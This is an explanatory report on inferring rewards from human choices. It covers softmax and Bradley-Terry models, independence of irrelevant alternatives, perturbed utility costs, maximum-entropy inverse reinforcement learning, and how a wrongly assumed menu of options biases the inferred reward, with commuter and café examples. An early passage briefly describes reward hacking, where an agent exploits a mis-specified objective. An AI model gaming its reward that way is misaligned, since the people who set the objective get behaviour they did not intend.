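# Learning rewards from choices when the menu of options is unknown

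## Learning a reward from choices: the basic models

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from what they choose. Its standard models come from psychology and economics, where researchers have fitted them to human choices since the 1920s, first to judgements of taste and later to choices such as which route to take to work. The models require data on both what the person chose and what else they could have chosen.

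A commuter takes the train to work. If a bus and a bicycle were also available, the trip is evidence that the commuter preferred the train to both, at least that morning. If the bus drivers were on strike, the trip is no evidence of how much the commuter likes the bus. The *menu* is the set of options the chooser could have picked, and the same trip supports different conclusions under different menus.

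### Why infer a reward instead of writing it down

A *reward* is a number for each option that stands for how much the chooser values it. Economists say "utility", and Koyejo's *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, treats the two words as equivalent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to collect more reward. Somebody has to supply that reward. This is easy for games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because winning, losing and the score are already numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful answer to a question, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from the same difficulty in robotics.

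A badly written reward can be worse than a vague one, because the program will pursue whatever the formula rewards. This is called reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often while optimising the objective exactly as specified. Inferring the reward from people avoids the hand-written formula, but it needs a model of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues concede that if this model is wrong, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

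Most of the evidence consists of demonstrations or comparisons. Take a language model, which receives a *prompt*, a piece of text, and writes a *response* one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word ("learn" and "-ing", say) from a fixed list. The model's policy gives every possible response a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (October 2026), gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A *demonstration* is an example of desired behaviour, such as a polite reply, written by an expert, with an explanation and a new deadline. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two displayed options is better, as when a labeller sees the polite reply next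 to one that amounts to "say you were busy" and marks the polite one. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, while developers of chat systems mostly learn their reward models from comparisons.

### Reward plus noise

A commuter who likes the train best still takes the bus now and then. The usual way to allow for this is the *random utility* model, which McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927. Each time a choice comes up, option $j$ gets a score

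$$U_j = r_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest score.

The noise can represent fickleness in the chooser, things that matter to the chooser but that the observer cannot see, or differences between people. McFadden notes that one person who draws new tastes on every occasion is formally equivalent to a group of people with fixed but differing tastes, from whom the experimenter picks at random. This equivalence is useful to an economist studying a population, but less convenient for anyone who pools the judgements of many labellers and speaks of "the" reward behind them.

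To get probabilities out of the model, one has to pick a distribution for the noise. The usual pick is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right, for which the probability that the noise stays below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x/\beta})$. The number $\beta$ sets how widely the noise spreads. The derivation is short, and Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, sets it out in full. Suppose option $j$ scores exactly $u$. It wins if every rival scores less than $u$, and since the noises are independent, the probability of that is a product over the rivals:

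$$\prod_{k \neq j} \exp\left(-e^{-(u-r_k)/\beta}\right) = \exp\Big(-e^{-u/\beta} \sum_{k \neq j} e^{r_k/\beta}\Big).$$

Now multiply by the probability density of option $j$ scoring $u$, which is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{-(u-r_j)/\beta} \exp\left(-e^{-(u-r_j)/\beta}\right).$$

Its last factor supplies the one term missing from the sum, so the sum now runs over the whole menu. Call that full sum $Z$. What remains is to add up over all possible values of $u$, and the substitution $z = e^{-u/\beta}$ makes this easy:

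$$P(j) = e^{r_j/\beta} \int_0^\infty e^{-Zz}\, dz = \frac{e^{r_j/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{menu}} e^{r_k/\beta}.$$

Under the *softmax choice rule*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and dividing by the *normalising constant* $Z$ makes the probabilities add to one.

Convenience is the better of two explanations for using Gumbel noise. Betancourt shows that the other distributions in the same family leave an integral with no closed-form solution. With normally distributed noise and tastes, McFadden found no convenient formula beyond two options and judged the computation impractical beyond four. The other explanation is that the Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random draws, so it would suit a chooser who rates each option by its best case. McFadden, who calls the distribution "Weibull", also reports that if the noises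 are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel noise yields the softmax rule. Anyone who reads softmax probabilities as a reward plus independent noise has therefore assumed Gumbel noise.

### A worked example

Let the commuter's rewards be 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for the bicycle, with $\beta = 1$. The exponentials are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, and their sum is $Z = 11.11$. Dividing each exponential by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.67 for the train, 0.24 for the bus and 0.09 for the bicycle.

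A learner runs this calculation backwards, from choices to rewards. Suppose it sees 665 train journeys, 245 bus journeys and 90 bicycle rides over 1,000 mornings. The ratio of train to bus journeys is 2.71, whose logarithm is almost exactly 1, so the train's reward is one unit higher than the bus's. The same arithmetic puts the bus one unit above the bicycle. The learner cannot tell from the data whether the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 12, 11 and 10, because a constant added to every reward cancels between the numerator and $Z$. The usual remedy is to fix one option's reward by convention. The learner also cannot separate the rewards from $\beta$, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged.

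With the rewards held fixed, $\beta$ controls how random the choices are. At $\beta = 2$, the train's share drops to 0.51 and the bicycle's rises to 0.19. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the train's share approaches 1. Zeng and colleagues also write $\exp(r/\beta)$, in a related model where $\beta$ is the weight on a penalty for departing from a default policy. Robotics papers usually write $\exp(\beta r)$, so that a *larger* $\beta$ means less random choice. Jeon and colleagues use this form, as does *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025). Their $\beta$, which this report calls *rationality*, is the inverse of the one defined above. Jeon and colleagues also justify the softmax rule without noise terms. If someone accepts an average reward within some margin of the best, the softmax rule is the most random way of choosing that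 meets this standard. A wider margin means lower rationality.

### Two options: the Bradley-Terry model

When the menu holds just two options, $a$ and $b$, the softmax rule reduces to

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a/\beta}}{e^{r_a/\beta} + e^{r_b/\beta}} = \sigma\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a \succ b$ means that the chooser prefers $a$. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Rodríguez gets to it directly in a set of lecture notes: the difference between two independent Gumbel noises follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is $\sigma$. For train against bus the formula gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. A learner with a pile of comparisons looks for the reward function that makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible, and each judgement involves a sum of two terms.

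Real judgements do not always fit these models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, notes that people's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. The survey also cites a result that if labellers differ in what they like, as in McFadden's crowd, no finite number of pairwise judgements can identify the mix of tastes among them, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

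### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing one softmax probability by another makes $Z$ disappear:

$$\frac{P(j)}{P(k)} = e^{(r_j - r_k)/\beta}.$$

The ratio does not depend on the other options in the menu. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). The commuter's probabilities under three menus are shown below, with the rewards unchanged and $\beta = 1$.

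| Option | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Train, bus, bicycle | Bicycle has a puncture | Second bus joins the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Bus | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Second bus | 2.72 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 0.09 | – | 0.07 |
| $Z$ | | 11.11 | 10.11 | 13.83 |

Every probability changes from menu to menu, but the ratio of the train's probability to the bus's stays at 2.72 to 1 (the table's figures are rounded). In 1959, Luce assumed that such ratios don't depend on the menu and derived the softmax formula from that assumption. Train (2009) recounts in *Logit* that the link to Gumbel noise came later.

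The last column shows a problem with the softmax rule. Suppose the second bus differs from the old one only in its paint. A commuter who does not care about paint should still take the train on two mornings in three and split the bus mornings between the two buses. The softmax rule instead raises the total for buses from 0.24 to 0.39, mostly by lowering the train's share. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden illustrates it with two bicycles and a pony. The shift can be realistic, though, because a second bus might shorten the wait and draw people away from other transport, as Betancourt points out. A learner that only sees the commuter choose from one menu cannot tell which case applies, because evidence about IIA has to come from choices under several menus.

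Text options often differ only in wording, since the same answer can be phrased in countless ways. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences over text violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and that training methods that assume IIA can reward responses people do not prefer.

### Menus on display and menus the learner must assume

Jeon and colleagues extend the softmax rule to nearly anything a person does around a robot. They treat it as a *reward-rational choice*, an approximately reward-maximising pick from a set of options. To use this approach, a designer has to state what the options were and which robot behaviour each one corresponds to. When someone hits the off switch, for example, the options are to press it or to do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot standing still from then on, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying on as planned.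 Pressing the switch therefore counts as choosing the first behaviour over the second.

In this scheme a menu may be explicit or implicit. With an explicit menu, the learner shows the person the options, as in a comparison between two items. With an implicit menu, the person acts and the learner has to assume what the options were. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take the menu to be every trajectory (sequence of states and actions) that the person could have demonstrated. This lets people search a vast set of possibilities on the learner's behalf without anyone having to list it. But Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the set, so the learner may get it wrong and infer a worse reward.

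A small grid world with a rug on the floor and a goal to reach shows how the assumed menu affects what can be learned from a choice. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it, when both end at the goal, rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal. One demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more, including every reward on which reaching the goal is bad, because the assumed menu contains paths that never reach the goal. Without those paths in the menu, the demonstration would give no information about the goal either.

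Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could choose which kind of feedback to request. They found that demonstrations worked best early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and that comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. The simulated people chose from the menu that the robot assumed, so the result shows how useful demonstrations are when that assumption holds.

The menu still matters when the chooser makes no mistakes. As rationality grows without limit, the softmax rule becomes a set of constraints requiring the chosen option's reward to be at least as high as that of every other option on the menu. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations this way, as preferences for the demonstrated trajectory over any alternative, but someone still has to specify the alternatives.

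These models assume complete information, meaning that the learner knows every option on the chooser's menu. Zeng and colleagues state this assumption both for computing choice probabilities from a known reward and for learning a reward from demonstrations, and they call it a limitation of the model.

The menu can cause two separate problems. It may be well defined but too large to sum over, like the set of all responses a language model could write. Or the learner may not know the menu, because it depended on what the chooser was able to do or happened to think of. A faster computer or a better approximation can help with the first problem but not the second, because neither can reveal which other replies to the professor the expert had thought of.

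## Why a choice probability depends on every option in the menu

The softmax choice rule can be derived from Gumbel noise, but it can also be derived without noise from the *perturbed utility* model, in which the chooser trades reward against a penalty. The penalty can take many forms, and its form determines how much of the menu a learner needs to know.

### Reward minus a cost

In a perturbed utility model, the chooser settles on a probability for every option instead of settling on one option. Write $A$ for the menu and $\pi$ for the probabilities. The chooser picks the $\pi$ that solves

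$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, c(\pi),$$

where the cost $c$ is a convex function, meaning that a blend of two distributions never costs more than the two cost on average. The reward term alone would put all the probability on the best option. The cost makes such concentration expensive, so the chooser gives up some reward to keep some spread, and a larger $\beta$ means more spread.

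Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, suggest that people may behave like this because avoiding mistakes takes effort, or because they are unsure what the options are worth and hedge. They cite experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva in which a large majority of subjects picked different options when they faced the same menu several times in a row, even though they knew it would repeat. Afterwards, subjects typically explained that they did not know which option was best and did not want to commit to one. Zeng and colleagues also apply the model to a language model in training. There the developers impose the cost to keep the language model close to where it started, so the cost is not a theory of behaviour.

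*Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023) explains that, for a fixed menu, every model that adds random noise to rewards has a matching convex penalty that yields the same choice probabilities. For Gumbel noise, the penalty is $\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, the negative of the distribution's entropy.

### The softmax rule with a reference policy

Many choosers have a default. A commuter may take the bus out of habit, and a language model has the probabilities it had before reward training. Call this default the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual cost of departing from it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

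$$c(\pi) = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

To find the best $\pi$, add $\lambda\left(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1\right)$ to the objective. This extra term is zero whenever the probabilities add to one, and $\lambda$ is a number to solve for later. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

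$$r(a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta + \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta} \cdot e^{\lambda/\beta - 1}.$$

The last factor is the same for every option. Since the probabilities add to one, it has to equal one divided by the sum of everything in front of it:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{b \in A} \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

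The numerator concerns option $a$ alone. The other options come in through $Z$, which has a term for each of them.

This is the maximum because, for any distribution $\pi$, the objective can be rearranged as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to the solution. That divergence is never negative, so the objective never exceeds $\beta \log Z$.

If the reference policy gives every option the same probability, those probabilities cancel and the choice rule reduces to the plain softmax. Suppose instead that the commuter with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for train, bus and bicycle has a strong bus habit, with reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the choice probabilities are 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03. The commuter is most likely to take the bus even though the train has the higher reward, so a learner who ignored the habit would conclude that the commuter likes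 the bus best.

The reference policy also limits the menu. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives an option zero probability, choosing it with any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite, so the chooser never picks it, however high its reward. Only options with probability above zero under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, called its *support*, contribute to $Z$.

### How the menu enters every update

A learner with demonstrations runs this model backwards. The logarithm of the probability of one demonstration $a$ is

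$$\log \pi(a) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) + \frac{r(a)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

The sum of these terms over all demonstrations is the log-likelihood, and the learner looks for the reward that maximizes it. Without the last term, $\log Z$, the learner could increase the log-likelihood without limit by raising the reward of the chosen option. The $\log Z$ term prevents this because it also grows with that reward.

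Suppose the reward is linear, $r(a) = \theta \cdot \phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ is a list of the option's features and $\theta$ a list of weights. The derivative of $\log Z$ is then an average over the menu:

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{b \in A} \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}\, \frac{\phi(b)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{b \in A} \pi(b)\, \phi(b).$$

So the gradient for one demonstration, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

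$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \Big( \phi(a) - \sum_{b \in A} \pi(b)\, \phi(b) \Big),$$

the features of the observed choice minus the features that the current model expects. If the reward is a neural network instead, the gradient of $r$ takes the place of $\phi$ and the rest stays the same.

The commuter's options have two features, "fast" and "sheltered". The train has both, the bus is only sheltered, and the bicycle has neither. The learner starts with both weights at zero, $\beta = 1$ and no default, so it assigns every option equal probability. It then observes one train journey.

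| Menu | Expected "fast" | Expected "sheltered" | Gradient for "fast" | Gradient for "sheltered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, bus, bicycle | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Train, bus | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Train, bicycle | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Train | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The commuter made the same choice in every row. When the bicycle has a puncture, every remaining option is sheltered, so the choice gives no evidence about shelter. When the buses are on strike, the choice could reflect a preference for speed or for shelter, so the learner credits both equally.

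Learning stops when the observed feature averages match the expected ones. Over the 1,000 mornings of the earlier example, with 665 train and 245 bus journeys, the commuter's average is 0.665 for "fast" and 0.91 for "sheltered". Weights of 1 and 1 reproduce both averages and recover the rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With linear rewards, the log-likelihood has no local peaks below its maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best weights. The peak is sharper when the features vary more across the menu. If every option shares a feature, changing that feature's weight doesn't change the log-likelihood, so no number of demonstrations will reveal the weight.

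### Maximum entropy, and a menu of taxi routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives the same formula from a different starting point. Many distributions over a menu reproduce the observed feature averages. If the reward is linear in the features, these distributions all earn the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences beyond those that the averages require. Its probabilities are proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi)$, with one weight in $\theta$ for each feature average. This is the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ and no default, and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the same weights.

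The maximum-entropy argument still needs a menu. When there are no averages to match, the highest-entropy distribution gives every option on the menu the same probability. Listing the bus twice in a menu of train, bus and bicycle therefore raises the bus's probability from one third to one half.

In Ziebart and colleagues' application, the options were whole driving routes. They collected location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and modelled the road network as more than 300,000 segments. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. But a route's reward is the sum of the rewards of its segments, and routes share segments. That allows a recursion. Give the destination a value of 1 and work backwards, computing for each segment $s$

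$$Z_s = e^{r(s)} \sum_{s'} Z_{s'},$$

where $s'$ runs over the segments that a driver can enter next. Repeating this step adds up the contributions of all routes up to a given length without writing any of them down.

In the experiment, the researchers summed over "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths", which was faster and excluded most routes that go in circles. The recursion could have handled the larger menu, so they chose to assume the smaller one. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route covered 79% of the distance the driver actually drove, compared with 72% for always predicting the fastest route. The learned reward is therefore useful for prediction, but this result is weaker evidence that the drivers weighed up the paths in that class, because a wrong menu can still produce good predictions on similar trips.

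A learner also has to decide what counts as one option. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two points, two of which begin on the same road. If the options are whole paths, each has a probability of one third. If the driver instead chooses at each junction by comparing the best path along each road, the path with its own first road has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each.

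### One number per menu

So far the cost has been an entropy or a KL divergence. Fudenberg and colleagues work out the general theory for costs that apply one convex function to each probability and add up the results, $c(\pi) = \sum_a c(\pi(a))$. As long as every option has a positive probability, the condition for the maximum is

$$r(a) + \lambda(A) = \beta\, c'(\pi(a)),$$

where $c'$ is the slope of the cost. The number $\lambda(A)$ is the same for every option on the menu, so the rivals of option $a$ affect its probability only through that number. For the entropy cost, $\lambda(A) = \beta - \beta \log Z$. In general it is low when a menu has many good options, and choice data can rank menus by it. Working out $\lambda(A)$ still requires the menu, because its value is whatever makes the probabilities add to one.

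Choice data can contradict these models. When the data cover every menu of two or three options and all probabilities are positive, Fudenberg and colleagues show that one of these models fits if and only if some increasing function $f$ makes the ratio $f(\pi(a))/f(\pi(b))$ the same in every menu that contains both $a$ and $b$. If $f$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, this condition is IIA and the cost is entropy. These models and random utility models overlap, but neither class contains the other. Some cost always reproduces a random utility model's choice probabilities on a single menu, but the same cost may not reproduce them on another menu.

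With other costs, the ratio of two probabilities can depend on the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues use the cost $-\sum_a \log \pi(a)$ and a menu with one option of reward 1 and $n$ options of reward 0. At $\beta = 1$ and $n = 1$, the better option has probability 0.62 and the worse one 0.38, a ratio of 1.62. With $n = 10$, the ratio falls to 1.10. Under the softmax rule, it would be 2.72 for both menus. A falling ratio fits a chooser who discriminates less carefully as the menu grows. A learner that knows this cost can recover the reward gap between the better option $a$ and a worse option $b$ as $1/\pi(b) - 1/\pi(a)$, which equals 1 for both menus. The learner needs both probabilities to do this, whereas under the softmax rule their ratio is enough.

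### A cost that makes poor options irrelevant

Entropy and KL costs become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so every option in the reference policy's support keeps some probability and adds a term to $Z$. The quadratic cost, half the sum of the squared probabilities, has no such steepness. Its solution is

$$\pi(a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(a) - \tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold at which the probabilities add to one.

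Let the commuter's rewards be 2, 1 and 0 again, with $\beta = 2$. Assume that only the train and the bus clear the threshold. Then $(2 - \tau)/2 + (1 - \tau)/2 = 1$, which gives $\tau = 0.5$ and choice probabilities of 0.75 for the train and 0.25 for the bus. The bicycle's reward is below 0.5, as assumed, so its probability is exactly zero.

Adding a hundred new ways to travel, each as unattractive as the bicycle, does not change the existing options' probabilities under the quadratic cost. The same is true of any option with a reward below 0.5. Under the softmax rule with the same $\beta$ and no default, the train's probability drops from 0.51 to 0.03, because a hundred small terms add up to a large $Z$. Adding a good option changes the probabilities under either rule. A second bus with a reward of 1 raises the quadratic threshold to 0.67 and lowers the train's probability from 0.75 to 0.67,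 so the quadratic cost does not fix the softmax rule's problem with duplicates.

This rule is called sparsemax in machine learning. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) computes the threshold by sorting the options from best to worst and adding them until the next one would fall below it. Someone who could produce the options in that order could stop there without looking at the rest. A reward learner does not yet know the rewards, so it can safely leave out an option only if it has some other reason to think the option is poor. The threshold also changes whenever the learner's reward estimates change.

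Zero probabilities also make learning harder. If the learner believes that the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and then sees a bicycle ride, the log-likelihood is minus infinity and its gradient gives no direction for updating the rewards. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (Lin, Yin and Liu, 2026) replaces the likelihood with a loss equal to the highest value that the chooser's objective can reach minus the reward of the chosen option. For the bicycle ride this loss is 1.125. With linear rewards, the gradient of the loss is the expected features minus the observed ones for any convex cost. With the entropy cost, minimizing the loss gives the same estimates as maximum likelihood. Every update therefore still depends on the menu, although under the quadratic cost only options above the threshold contribute to the expected features.

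It is hard to tell which cost describes people better by looking for options that nobody picks, because data cannot distinguish a zero probability from a very small one, a point of McFadden's that Fudenberg and colleagues repeat. Lin and colleagues estimated the cost together with the reward on Swissmetro, a standard data set on travel choices. Their models predicted held-out choices significantly better than the softmax rule did, so the entropy cost is not the best available description of those travellers.

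Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen (2021), in *A perturbed utility route choice model*, apply a cost of this kind to a very large menu: the possible routes through a big road network, whose number they compare to the number of atoms in the universe. Earlier models either gave every route some probability or relied on researchers to pick a shortlist. Fosgerau and colleagues apply the cost to the traffic on each road link instead of to each route. They choose a cost that is flat at zero, so links that are no use for a trip carry no traffic. They prove that the result is equivalent to a choice among all routes without loops, and they estimate the model without a shortlist, by linear regression using 1,337,096 location traces from Greater Copenhagen. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) extends the approach to drivers who decide step by step, and also allows zero probabilities.

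### A menu too large to sum over, or a menu nobody knows

The Copenhagen model needs a road map but no list of routes, and it treats every road on the map as available to every driver. Some roads carry no traffic because they are slow. Others may be empty because drivers have never heard of them, but the model attributes both cases to the cost of travel. Fosgerau and colleagues suggest treating the routes along the roads it predicts drivers will use as a *consideration set*, the options that a chooser noticed or thought of, but this works only for drivers who know the map.

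The model therefore solves the problem of computing with a menu too large to sum over, but the learner must still know which options are in it. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) describe the normalising constant as the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy method and estimate it from sampled behaviour. Recursions, samples and quadratic costs all address this computational problem.

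All of them need a menu to start from, so none helps when the menu is unknown. The learner can't solve this by assuming the menu that makes the observed choice most probable, because that menu contains only the chosen option. The choice then has a probability of 1 under every possible reward, so it gives the learner no information about the reward.

Both problems can occur in the same data. The expert who wrote the polite reply to the professor may have considered only three replies. Sampling more replies brings an estimate of $Z$ closer to the sum over every possible string of words, which is the wrong number if the expert's menu was those three replies.

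## What a wrong menu does to the inferred reward

A learner that assumes the wrong menu can misjudge how strongly a person likes an option, or infer that they dislike something they like. The error depends on which options the assumed menu adds or leaves out, and on whether the person would have chosen them.

### Unavailable or disliked

Under the softmax rule with a reference policy, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of options $a$ and $b$ is

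$$\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

With enough data, a learner can estimate the left-hand side, which determines the sum of the two terms on the right but not either term alone. If $b$ becomes ten times rarer relative to $a$ under the reference policy, the log ratio rises by $\log 10 = 2.30$, just as it would if the reward of $b$ dropped by $2.30\beta$. The learner therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether an option was rarely available or the chooser disliked it.

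The commuter with the punctured bicycle takes the bus on 27% of mornings when both the train and the bus run. If the bus runs only every other morning, that share halves to 13%. A learner who assumes the bus runs daily would then infer a reward gap between train and bus of $\log(0.8655/0.1345) = 1.86$ instead of 1. A different commuter, who has a daily bus and likes it less, would produce the same long-run shares. The learner could tell the two commuters apart with a bus timetable, but not by observing more mornings.

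### A preference with the wrong sign

In that example the learner exaggerates a preference that the commuter really has, but it can also get the direction of a preference wrong. Suppose a café sells coffee in small, medium and large cups, and a feature $x$ is 0, 1 and 2 for these sizes. A customer's reward is $\theta x$ with $\theta = 1$, so the customer prefers bigger cups. Let $\beta = 1$. The café has run out of large cups, so the customer chooses between small and medium, and buys a medium $\sigma(1) = 73.1\%$ of the time.

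The learner sees only the receipts and assumes that all three sizes were available. As with any softmax model with linear rewards, the best estimate of $\theta$ makes the expected feature equal the observed average, which is 0.731:

$$\frac{e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta}}{1 + e^{\theta} + e^{2\theta}} = 0.731.$$

Write $y = e^\theta$ and multiply out the fraction. The result is a quadratic equation,

$$1.269\,y^2 + 0.269\,y - 0.731 = 0,$$

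whose positive solution is $y = 0.660$. The estimate is $\theta = \log y \approx -0.41$, so the learner concludes that the customer prefers smaller cups.

A customer with no size preference would buy cups of average size 1 from the assumed menu. The observed customer's average is 0.731, which looks like a preference for less coffee. Even a strong preference for big cups could not correct this impression, because the average cannot exceed 1 when large cups are unavailable. A customer who always bought a medium coffee would get an estimate of exactly zero. Additional receipts make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it.

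The learner does better if it suspects that large cups were scarce. Give the large cup a reference weight of $w$, against 1 for each of the other sizes. The equation becomes $1.269\,w y^2 + 0.269\,y - 0.731 = 0$, with these solutions:

| Assumed weight of the large cup | Estimated $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.41 |

Even a weight of one tenth costs the learner more than half of the true preference.

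The sign flips because the three sizes share the weight $\theta$. If the learner fitted a separate reward to each size, it would correctly find the medium cup one unit better than the small one. It would also push the large cup's reward down without limit, since nobody bought one. With a shared weight, this error about the large cup also distorts the rewards inferred for the other two.

### How added options bias the estimate

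The same effect appears whenever an assumed menu contains the whole true menu plus some extra options. Under such a menu, the probability of a choice $a$ is

$$P_{\text{assumed}}(a) = P_{\text{true}}(a) \cdot s(\theta), \qquad s(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{b \in \text{true menu}} e^{r(b)/\beta}}{\sum_{b \in \text{assumed menu}} e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, derive this factor and interpret it as the probability that the chooser would pick an option that was really available if offered the assumed menu. In the café, $s(1) = 0.33$.

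For each choice, the learner's log-likelihood is the correct one plus $\log s(\theta)$. Maximising the total therefore pulls $\theta$ towards values that make $s(\theta)$ large by assigning low reward to the missing options. If those options were poor to begin with, $s$ is close to 1 near the true $\theta$, so moving away from it increases $s$ very little. The bias is worst when the chooser would have strongly preferred the missing options. If the learner instead leaves out options that were available, the harm is smaller under the softmax rule, because independence of irrelevant alternatives allows estimation on a subset of the menu. However, Guevara objects in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* that Crawford and colleagues apply this result imprecisely.

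Crawford and colleagues measured the bias in simulations. A thousand simulated people with a true preference weight of 2 each made ten choices from up to five options. The researchers always estimated the weight as if everyone had all five. When everyone did, the average error was 0.005. When 10% of the people were missing one randomly selected option, the estimate fell short by 0.22, and when half of them were, it fell short by 0.72. When 30% of the people had only two of the five options, the shortfall was 1.14, more than half of the true weight. Unlike in the café example, the estimates kept the correct sign, because the missing options were random and most people still had good ones. When the missing option was always the person's favourite, restricting just 10% of the people made the estimate fall short by 0.35 to 0.74, depending on how far the favourite was ahead of the runner-up.

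Crawford and colleagues also fitted a model in which the preference weight could differ from person to person. With 10% of the people missing an option, the estimated average weight was almost right, but the estimated weights had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Everyone in the simulation had identical tastes, so this apparent variation came from differences in their menus.

### Five classes of wrong menu

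Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examined this problem in a workshop paper, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap one in dull packaging with more peanuts inside. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But the shopper's menu had only one item, so the purchase carries no information about any of these preferences.

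Freedman and colleagues sort wrong menus by two properties. The first is whether the assumed menu leaves out options the person had, adds options the person lacked, or both. The second is whether the option with the highest true reward across the two menus is in both of them (classes starting with A) or only in the assumed one (classes starting with B). The peanuts belong to class B2 if the shopper would have preferred the cheap pack.

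| Class | Best option | Assumed menu, compared with the true one | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | in both menus | leaves options out | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | in both menus | adds options | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | in both menus | does both | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | only in the assumed menu | adds options | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | only in the assumed menu | does both | 2.059 | 6.38 |

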